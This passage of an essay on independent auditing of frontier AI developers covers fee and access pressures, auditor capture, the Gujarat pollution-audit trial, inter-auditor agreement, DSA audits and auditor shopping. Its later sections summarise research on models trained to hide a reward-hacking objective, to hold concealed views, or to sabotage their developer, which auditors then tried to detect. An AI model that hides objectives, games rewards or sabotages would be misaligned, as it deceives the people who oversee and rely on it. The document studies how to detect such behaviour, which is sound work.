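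The Illinois deadline still applies. Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify potential auditors before January 2028, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires a real one.

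## What makes an auditor independent

A small audit firm could obey the Illinois Act's bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the audit's result. It could still earn half its income from Northfield, the developer it audits, employ three of Northfield's former engineers, and rely on getting next year's contract. Whether such a firm is independent depends on the definition of independence.

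Accountants separate independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if the evidence and the criteria alone decide the opinion. This is a state of mind, so outsiders can't inspect it. An auditor is independent in appearance if an informed outsider who knew all the auditor's ties would see no good reason to doubt the opinion. An auditor who owns Northfield shares might still report honestly, while one with no ties might be lenient because they like Northfield's engineers. Rules mostly deal with appearance, because shares and contracts leave records that outsiders such as the hospital group can check.

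An auditor can have opinions and still be independent. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) accept that evaluators will have values and views about AI, but ask that those views not determine the findings in advance.

### How auditors lose their independence

The most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is the fee. Outside evaluations of frontier models usually happen because a developer invites or pays for them, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms either way. A fixed fee does not remove the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. If Northfield pays the same amount whatever the report contains, the auditor still knows that Northfield will choose next year's auditor.

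Consulting contracts further weaken an auditor's independence. A firm that helped Northfield design Heron's filters would be evaluating its own advice if it later audited them. Consulting may also bring in more money than the audit, which lets a client reward leniency with consulting work while leaving the audit fee unchanged.

Equity is a particular problem in AI because many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and still hold shares. A damaging report could lower the value of those shares. Auditors can't always sell them at short notice, since many frontier developers are private companies. Even an auditor who has never worked in the industry may hold a small stake in it through an index fund.

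People also move between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes for a job at Northfield has a reason to be lenient, and one who has just left may have to judge a friend's work. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. His history is not evidence of bias, and someone who has worked at a developer probably knows better where to look. But it illustrates how hard it is to find experts who have never worked for a developer.

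Familiarity can bias an auditor who has no financial tie to the client. Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued in two papers on accountants that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, choosing honest auditors is not enough to prevent bias.

Dependence on access matters more in AI than in accounting, where seeing the client's books is a routine part of the job. Model evaluators mostly get access because the developer agrees to give it. METR reports on its website that AI companies have given it model access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator in that position could refuse every fee and still lose a great deal by angering a developer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings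 that could jeopardise future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the risk that researchers who test models without an agreement will lose their accounts or receive legal threats.

### Capture without bribery

A developer can bribe an auditor for a particular finding, but capture is slower and may involve no bargain. Suppose Heron's auditors have worked in Northfield's offices for two years. They eat with the safety team and read the same papers. Both groups agree that biological weapons are the risk that matters, so the auditors test thoroughly whether Heron helps people make them but never check whether it gives nurses the wrong drug doses. When a draft finding looks harsh, they remember how hard the engineers worked and soften a sentence. Nobody has lied, but the hospital group receives a report that doesn't cover drug doses, the risk it most needed to know about.

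Kalkar and colleagues think the conditions for this already exist. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. They quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier company employees and warned of an ideological "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues also argue that the concentration on catastrophic risk puts the developers' agenda ahead of more common harms. This last argument needs some discounting, because several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI as people use it, and would gain if audits covered more everyday harms. Legislators in Illinois also chose to focus on catastrophe, and there are good reasons to care about it. But the general mechanism is plausible. Kalkar and colleagues note that forensic scientists had to build safeguards against bias because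 expertise and good intentions did not protect them from it.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Embedding should give evaluators a much better view of how a company works, but it also puts them in the position of Heron's auditors above. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings have already appeared. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection in the contract, and suggests rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity. Each new evaluator would then have to learn how the company works. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment.

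### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

To measure how far an auditor's incentives distort reports, a researcher needs to know both the truth and what the auditor wrote. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that obtained both. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

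Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gas, and report the readings to the regulator. The rules already contained safeguards like those people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

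The researchers drew up a provisional list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half of them to a reformed system. They then removed plants that turned out to be ineligible, using the same criteria for both halves. That left 473 plants, most of them textile factories, with 233 in the reformed system and 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts.

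- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** A pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, whatever they reported.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
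- **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

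| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just under the legal limit (75–100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Auditors in the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers. The re-checks showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. The cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that auditors invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

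Some audit firms worked in both systems, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. But when Duflo and colleagues also subtracted the re-check readings, to allow for real differences in pollution, the estimate for these firms became too imprecise to be statistically significant.

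The reformed plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system enlarged the average effect. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to about 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings genuine. They tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

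Almost all the cleaning up happened at the dirtiest plants, because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories responded to honest reports when those reports could hurt them, but a bad report under the White House accord carries no such threat.

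### Why Gujarat does not settle who should pay

At every reformed plant, the experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone re-checked the work, all at once. To isolate the effect of central payment, the researchers would have needed another group of plants where the pool paid but the plants still chose their own auditors, at the usual price and without re-checks. They had too few plants to test each part separately.

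They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a pool pays the auditors but the factory still chooses them, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. If the fee goes up and nobody checks the audits, an auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford the sampling.

Two findings hint at which parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Audit firms that had recently had a re-check also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised their work there might be checked too. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. They suggest that checking reports and rewarding accuracy helped,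 but give little indication of whether it mattered who paid the fee.

Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain why the auditors became more honest. The average fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more than skipping it. For many audit firms, honest auditing was probably no more profitable than the old way of working.

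Gujarat has since adopted much of the package. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* describes a revised scheme, dated January 2015, with randomly assigned auditors, a predetermined fee and expert re-checks. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor the regulator can influence the match, and factories pay a fixed fee. Factories can therefore no longer use payment to reward or punish auditors. Both organisations have ties to the original study, and J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate audits became under the statewide scheme.

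Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would be harder in AI. A second team could rerun Heron's refusal tests on the same version of the model, just as it can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. But it couldn't use a measurement to check an auditor's opinion that Northfield's safeguards are "adequate", so nobody could pay a bonus for getting that opinion right.

### The argument against client-paid auditors

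Many people conclude from cases like Gujarat that nobody can trust an auditor whom the auditee pays. The reasoning has four premises:

1. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee.
2. The auditor wants more work from this developer or from others like it.
3. The developer would rather have a favourable report than an accurate one.
4. Nothing else in the auditor's position outweighs that pressure.

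The audited party normally hires the auditor directly. When Duflo and colleagues wrote, they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are partly comparable because some agencies charge investors instead of the companies they rate.

Ratings also provide the best support for premise 2. Strobl and Xia, whose study Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Payment by the rated companies could explain a general gap, but the larger gap in these cases suggests that the hope of future business also matters.

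Premise 3 is mostly but not entirely true. Northfield's managers have good reason to want an accurate private account of Heron's faults, even if they would like the public summary to be more favorable. A client may also pay extra for a strict auditor if its customers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. In a separate paper, Duflo and her co-authors found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy charged more, though the premium was evidently not enough to keep auditors honest under the old system.

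Financial auditing is mainly relevant to premise 4. American companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but since 2002 an oversight board has decided who may audit public companies, investigated bad work and set fines. Auditors also face limits on what else they can sell to the companies they audit. Congress did not adopt the rotation rule that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported. Large audit firms' need to protect their reputations should help, but Duflo and colleagues take recent American history as evidence that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. Brundage and colleagues say financial audits had become rubber stamps before the 2008 crisis.

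Separating auditors from their own firm's commercial work may matter too. Griffin and Tang studied one rating agency's judgements of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that rated the securities, and differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI audit firm could similarly keep the lead auditor away from sales and contract renewals.

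Some of the Gujarat firms filed flattering reports at one plant and more truthful ones at another in the same year, under different terms. An auditor paid by the company it audits can be accurate if somebody checks the work and the auditor has something to lose. Frontier AI audits mostly lack both conditions at present, so the warning against trusting client-paid auditors is sound in practice, even though it is false that such auditors can never be accurate.

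### Changing who pays and who chooses

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start with money from its founding members. With a pooled fund, an auditor's income would no longer depend on satisfying one developer. However, if the Forum, which is the developers' own industry body, also decided which auditors got the money, auditors would depend on the developers as a group instead. Kalkar and colleagues describe a fund with its own administrator. If Northfield disputed a finding, the administrator would choose a separate panel to review it and pay the panel from a protected reserve.

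The regulator could also commission the audit and fund it with a levy. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already require an independent expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. This fits the lesson many people draw from Gujarat, that auditing at the client's expense does less harm when the client doesn't control the money. But some of the risk shifts to the government, which may also prefer lenient auditors if it wants its national AI companies to win a race.

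Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural buyers of audits because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. This is persuasive for ordinary losses, such as a customer's lawsuit over a faulty answer, but less so for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. An insurer that excludes AI risks from its policies also has no reason to pay for an audit.

Random assignment would stop Northfield from picking the most lenient auditor. But frontier evaluators specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a simple draw could send the wrong experts. A regulator could instead draw from a list of teams that each cover all the needed specialties, and keep each team in place for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work like financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn the client's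 books.

Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a payment model because there is so little evidence from outside Gujarat, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The White House accord and the Illinois Act came after their paper, and neither adopted an alternative.

### Limits on ties, and the AEF-1 standard

Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Specialist AI auditors would struggle to stay below these limits because they have so few possible clients. Even a specialist firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees would get almost 17 per cent of its income from each. A large professional services firm such as Accenture, the consulting company with which Anthropic partnered to create an evaluation practice, could earn large fees from one developer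 and stay far below 10 per cent. A fee cap on its own therefore favours the big firms that are most likely to have consulting work to protect.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. Brundage and colleagues would allow exceptions where a long wait would exclude too many experts. An engineer who recently left Northfield could then do one narrow technical job as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit. Their rules on shares are also stricter for lead auditors, who should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while everyone else on the team should disclose what they own. A lead auditor with no conflicts could still get around both rules by signing whatever a conflicted subcontractor writes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this but say it could happen under any rules.

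The first standard for this kind of work is AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, recommends it as a baseline for contracts with developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 has several requirements:

- payment must not depend on the results;
- evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer;
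- evaluators must be free to choose their own methods and measures;
- reports must identify the evaluator and state the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

AEF-1 could do the most good on access. If Northfield gave its evaluators four days and no view of the safety filters, readers would at least learn that. A common contract also makes it harder for a developer to shop around for an evaluator who will accept worse terms. But disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest. The evaluators also wrote their own standard. METR, a founding member of the Forum, says in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that its staff contributed to it. This is a normal way for a profession to begin, but it is also a reason to want someone else to set the next version. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), also asks evaluators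 to declare conflicts. In mid-2026, the European Commission's AI Office sought experts for a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators of general-purpose models should have.

### Too few people outside the developers

One objection to all these limits is that hardly anyone outside the developers can audit a frontier model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff, but it belongs to a government. Someone who knows how to draw out a model's hidden abilities may well have learned at a frontier developer, hold shares in it and be able to earn more by going back. If a regulator banned equity,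 required a two-year wait, capped fees at 10 per cent and rotated the remaining auditors, Northfield might find nobody to hire.

One reply is that much of an audit calls for other skills. Security auditors know how to check who has access to a company's files, and an experienced investigator can interview staff about a release decision. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the setting where the AI will be used, which for Heron would mean someone who understands hospitals. But these people can't replace the specialists. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, participants rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification.

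Universities are the most promising source of more specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also propose tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Some of the graduate students will hope to work for the developers they audit, so recruiting them would ease the shortage but wouldn't stop staff from moving between auditors and developers.

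Developers cause part of the shortage of auditors, because people learn to audit frontier systems by working with those systems, and developers decide who gets access. A small audit firm may also decline to audit the most dangerous systems because a lawsuit from a developer could ruin it. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that somebody remains liable when a model causes harm.

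Better pay and terms might also attract more firms. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, auditors offered to take on more plants than the reformed system had. But those firms were already certified, and it takes far longer to train someone to test a frontier model than to sample waste water. Brundage and colleagues warn that if demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, audits will likely be hurried and low-quality.

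The shortage of specialists is a strong argument against strict rules on who may do audits, at least for now. It is a much weaker argument against changing who hires and pays the auditors, because a fund or a regulator can hire the same specialists that Northfield would have chosen.

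## Why inspectors disagree about the same company

Even if a regulator chose Northfield's auditors, paid them a fixed fee and ruled out every financial tie, two of them could still reach different conclusions. Suppose Northfield has 100 controls (safeguards and procedures, such as a filter on weapons requests or a rule about who may approve a release) and 20 of them are deficient. Two invented audit firms, Alder and Birch, each send five auditors, and every auditor examines all 100 controls independently. Alder's auditors report 12, 13, 12, 11 and 12 deficient controls, while Birch's report 12, 28, 16, 24 and 20.

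Alder's auditors are biased, because they all err in the same direction, by about eight controls. Birch's auditors are noisy, because their reports scatter widely, although the average is exactly right. Statisticians often combine the two kinds of error by averaging the squared errors. The result equals the bias squared plus the variance, which is the average squared distance of the reports from their own mean. This is 64 + 0.4 = 64.4 for Alder and 0 + 32 = 32 for Birch. Alder does worse by this measure, but its reports would look more reliable to the hospital group, which doesn't know the true number.

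Anyone with several reports on the same company can measure noise by comparing them. Measuring bias also requires knowing the right answer, so the researchers in Gujarat had to send their own teams to re-measure the chimneys' emissions.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose one auditor from each firm gives every control a pass or a fail.

| | Birch passes | Birch fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
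| Alder passes | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Alder fails | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 80 of 100 controls, but one passes 82 per cent of them and the other 78 per cent, so much of that agreement could be chance. If each gave verdicts at random in those proportions, both would pass a control 0.82 × 0.78 = 64 per cent of the time and both would fail it 0.18 × 0.22 = 4 per cent of the time, so they would agree on about 68 per cent of controls.

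Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of AI models as auditors, uses it to compare pairs of them. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two auditors achieved only 38 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. This matters to a reader looking for problems because, in the table, 30 controls failed with at least one auditor but only 10 failed with both.

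The same raw agreement can give a different kappa. In *Arya Forge* (2026), two reviewers running on the same AI model checked the numbers in 200 financial records. They also agreed 80 per cent of the time, but their kappa was 0.573, which implies that chance would have produced only about 53 per cent agreement. When faults are rare, kappa can be low even if raw agreement is high. If two auditors each fail five controls out of 100 and never pick the same one, they agree on 90 per cent but have a kappa slightly below zero. If both pass everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and their perfect agreement provides no evidence that either could recognise a fault.

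A disagreement between grades 2 and 3 is less serious than one between 0 and 3, so weighted kappa gives partial credit for grades that are close. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade to 60 per cent and came within one grade on all but one control. Weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the formula penalised larger gaps. The assessors mostly disagreed where a document described a safeguard but they could find nothing in the system that enforced it. An auditor of Northfield would face the same choice if the safety policy required a scan before every release but the auditor could find no log of one.

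### Food inspectors and factory auditors

A food inspector who reports twice as many violations as a colleague may be stricter, or may have visited dirtier kitchens. We can only tell which if both inspect the same kitchen. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial that did this with the health department of King County, Washington.

Half of the county's food inspectors, chosen at random, took part in peer review. Ho explains that for 16 weeks they spent one day a week inspecting with a randomly chosen colleague, taking turns to lead while each scored the violations separately. They disagreed about 60 per cent of the time when scoring identical conditions. Some disagreed about how serious a risk was, and others about how the health code applied to what they saw (the federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages). The inspectors then discussed the most confusing items in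 weekly meetings.

Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. Peer review increased recorded violations by 17 to 19 per cent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone, so the spread between inspectors also appeared to narrow. The county has since made peer review standard practice. Citation counts can't show whether inspectors became more accurate or merely stricter, but the trial is still good evidence that colleagues can bring their standards closer by comparing judgements on the same case.

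Officials outside restaurant inspection also reach inconsistent decisions. Ho cites a study of 40 nuclear inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10 per cent to over 60 per cent. In New York, one immigration judge granted asylum in 6 per cent of cases and another in 91 per cent, although their office assigned cases without regard to their merits.

The same inspector can also be inconsistent within a single day. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors, covering 3,399 restaurants, grocers and schools in three states, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018). Citations fell by 3.2 per cent with each further inspection in the day, and by 5.1 per cent when a visit might prolong the shift, as The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more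 lenient toward restaurants* reported. Inspectors also cited more violations straight after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if the two declines disappeared and this increase doubled. If AI auditors behave similarly, they would cite fewer problems in Northfield's release records when reading them late on the last afternoon than straight after visiting a developer with poor compliance.

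Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined private auditors, whose position is closer to that of an AI audit firm. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same supplier over time and allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

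| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One extra training course for the best-trained member | 0.14 more violations |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Who paid for the audit mattered too, which fits the last section's account of financial pressure, but it didn't matter much more than who was on the team. The auditing company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes the comparisons fairer, though the assignment was not random. As in King County, nobody knew the true number of violations, but a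 supplier's working conditions don't depend on whether its auditors are men or women, so at least some of these differences must come from the auditors.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Unlike Ho, AI researchers can create the fault that inspectors look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

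The exercise is therefore better evidence about access than about judgement. Because only one team worked without the data, nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to the team rather than the missing data. But the result suggests that two competent firms could reach opposite conclusions about Heron because Northfield gave them different materials. Readers could not know this unless both reports described the access each firm had.

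A team can't repeat an audit once it has learned the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that they could start afresh each time. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

One model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. An auditing agent identified this in one of 16 runs when it used ordinary conversation, and in eight of 16 when it had a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features. At that success rate, two audits of the same model by the same agent with the same tools would disagree about half the time. With two other tools, the agent succeeded in 15 runs.

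More material did not always help. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program, it caught models deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, partly because it followed Petri's leads and explored less on its own. A human auditor who receives a thick file from Northfield's safety team could make the same mistake. These rates apply to one small AI investigator and to faults that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

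Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had more success with an easier task. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company but had not trained to hide the sabotage, and did not flag two harmless models. The result is encouraging for detecting obvious faults, but the study had only one human auditor, so it doesn't measure how much auditors would agree.

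### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024, and the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them.

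The duties most like those in frontier AI laws are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks to things like public health and civic debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports. Most auditors checked that the platform had a documented process and gave a favourable conclusion. Only FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached negative conclusions on these duties. Among other gaps, X said it had separately assessed data-related risks but could not produce the assessment.

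FTI's result could mean that FTI was stricter than other auditors or that X was less compliant than other platforms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, prefers FTI's approach but accepts that X may have been less compliant to begin with. Compact (2026), a Dutch trade magazine, reports that every first-year audit except Wikipedia's contained some negative conclusions on other duties.

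The firms differed on whether to judge compliance with duties that the European Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, since the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. EY therefore gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. FTI judged X's compliance with such duties anyway. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip provisions, and argues that audits matter most for the provisions under investigation.

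X rejected FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35 and hired BDO, a member of the same industry group, for the following year. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on which FTI had been negative. BDO labelled its overall opinion negative because of those gaps, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". An improvement at X is unlikely to explain the change, since X had rejected FTI's advice, but the two auditors had different policies on when to give a conclusion.

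Auditors can also agree on a verdict without doing the same work. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares eight reports on Article 26(2), under which platforms must let users label paid promotions. All eight platforms passed. The only step common to all eight audits was asking the company's managers how the system worked. Five audits checked whether the label was visible to users, and two checked its translations. Only Deloitte disclosed a sample size, which was one video. EY wrote five of the eight reports, and even those varied considerably in detail. Since every platform passed, kappa would be undefined here, and the results don't show that the auditors could have recognised a bad labelling system.

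One cause is that the auditors let the companies interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta barred it from giving opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used Facebook's own definitions, such as 72 hours for handling something "without undue delay". BDO's report likewise makes X responsible for interpretations and benchmarks. The Illinois Act also lets developers set many of their own thresholds, so two AI companies could pass similar audits while meeting very different standards.

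KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, found that negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent in the second year. Platforms may have improved, but changes of auditor and withheld conclusions make that hard to judge.

### Shopping for an auditor

Companies can take advantage of disagreement between auditors even when every auditor is honest. Suppose Northfield's safeguards are deficient, and each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing them. If the auditors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five auditors would pass Northfield is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. With ten auditors, it rises to about 89 per cent.

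If a company can choose which audit report to publish, random differences between auditors become bias in the published findings. Birch's five auditors were right on average, but if Northfield could choose among their reports, it would publish the one that found 12 deficient controls. The hospital group would then be no better off than if it had relied on Alder.

Five complete audits would be expensive, and discarding one would be risky in Illinois, where a developer must publish a redacted version of the report. But Northfield could find out how lenient each firm is before signing a contract. It could ask each firm how it would treat a safeguard with no log to support it, or look up the opinions the firm has given other developers. It could also commission private trial audits, which lawyers already recommend as preparation, and then hire the most lenient firm.

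X's change of auditor fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove a motive. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and AliExpress also did so. Albert argues that X could expect BDO to withhold its conclusions, because the industry group had published its guidance. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors. These terms would prevent a company from bargaining over access or publication, but auditors who sign identical contracts can still differ in strictness. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they approached, and every trial audit, would address this kind of shopping more directly.

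### Making auditors more consistent

Shared criteria with clear definitions should help most where auditors are now guessing. For example, a standard could require auditors to fail a safeguard that appears only in a policy document unless they see a log. The assessors in the security study settled such cases by taking the lower score.

*Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) notes that rules have reduced differences between judges in sentencing, but that overly complex rules can widen differences between officials. Readers can also disagree about a single sentence. In *CrossAudit* (2026), two AI auditors received the same rulebook. One applied a rule according to its purpose and found no violation, while the other enforced its exact wording. This was one pair of models in one run, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

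Auditors who share a definition may still differ in how readily they find fault. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI models looked for invalid shortcuts in the same 300 solutions to science problems, under the same instructions. Two each flagged about 26 per cent, and the third flagged 46 per cent. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reports that practitioners largely approved a proposed set of audit requirements, but acknowledges that this does not show that following them would make auditors agree more often. Testing that would require several auditors to examine the same system.

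King County's peer-review programme is the best-tested remedy for disagreement between inspectors. Ho and Sherman found no other randomised trial of peer review inside a government agency. The US Food and Drug Administration's standardisation process already checks each inspector every three years. A standards body could run a similar calibration exercise for AI auditors by giving every audit firm the same model with planted faults and the same invented company files, then publishing how each firm did. Because the organisers would know the right answers, they could measure bias as well as noise, whereas King County could not measure bias. They would need new faults each time, since auditors would soon learn the old ones.

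If each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing Northfield, requiring two independent auditors to pass it cuts the chance of a wrong pass to 4 per cent. But honest auditors also sometimes fail sound developers. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, requiring two passes raises a sound developer's chance of failing from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. An arbitrator could examine the cases where the two auditors disagree.

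Pooling evidence from several investigations works better than counting their verdicts when a fault is hard to find. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that investigate models with planted faults. With realistic tools, a single investigation found the cause 10 to 13 per cent of the time, while an agent that pooled the findings of several investigations found it 42 per cent of the time, according to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*. A majority vote among those investigations would usually have missed the cause. Repeating every audit in full would strain a field with so few specialists, so repeating a random fifth of the work, as the Gujarat colleges did, would be a cheaper way to start.

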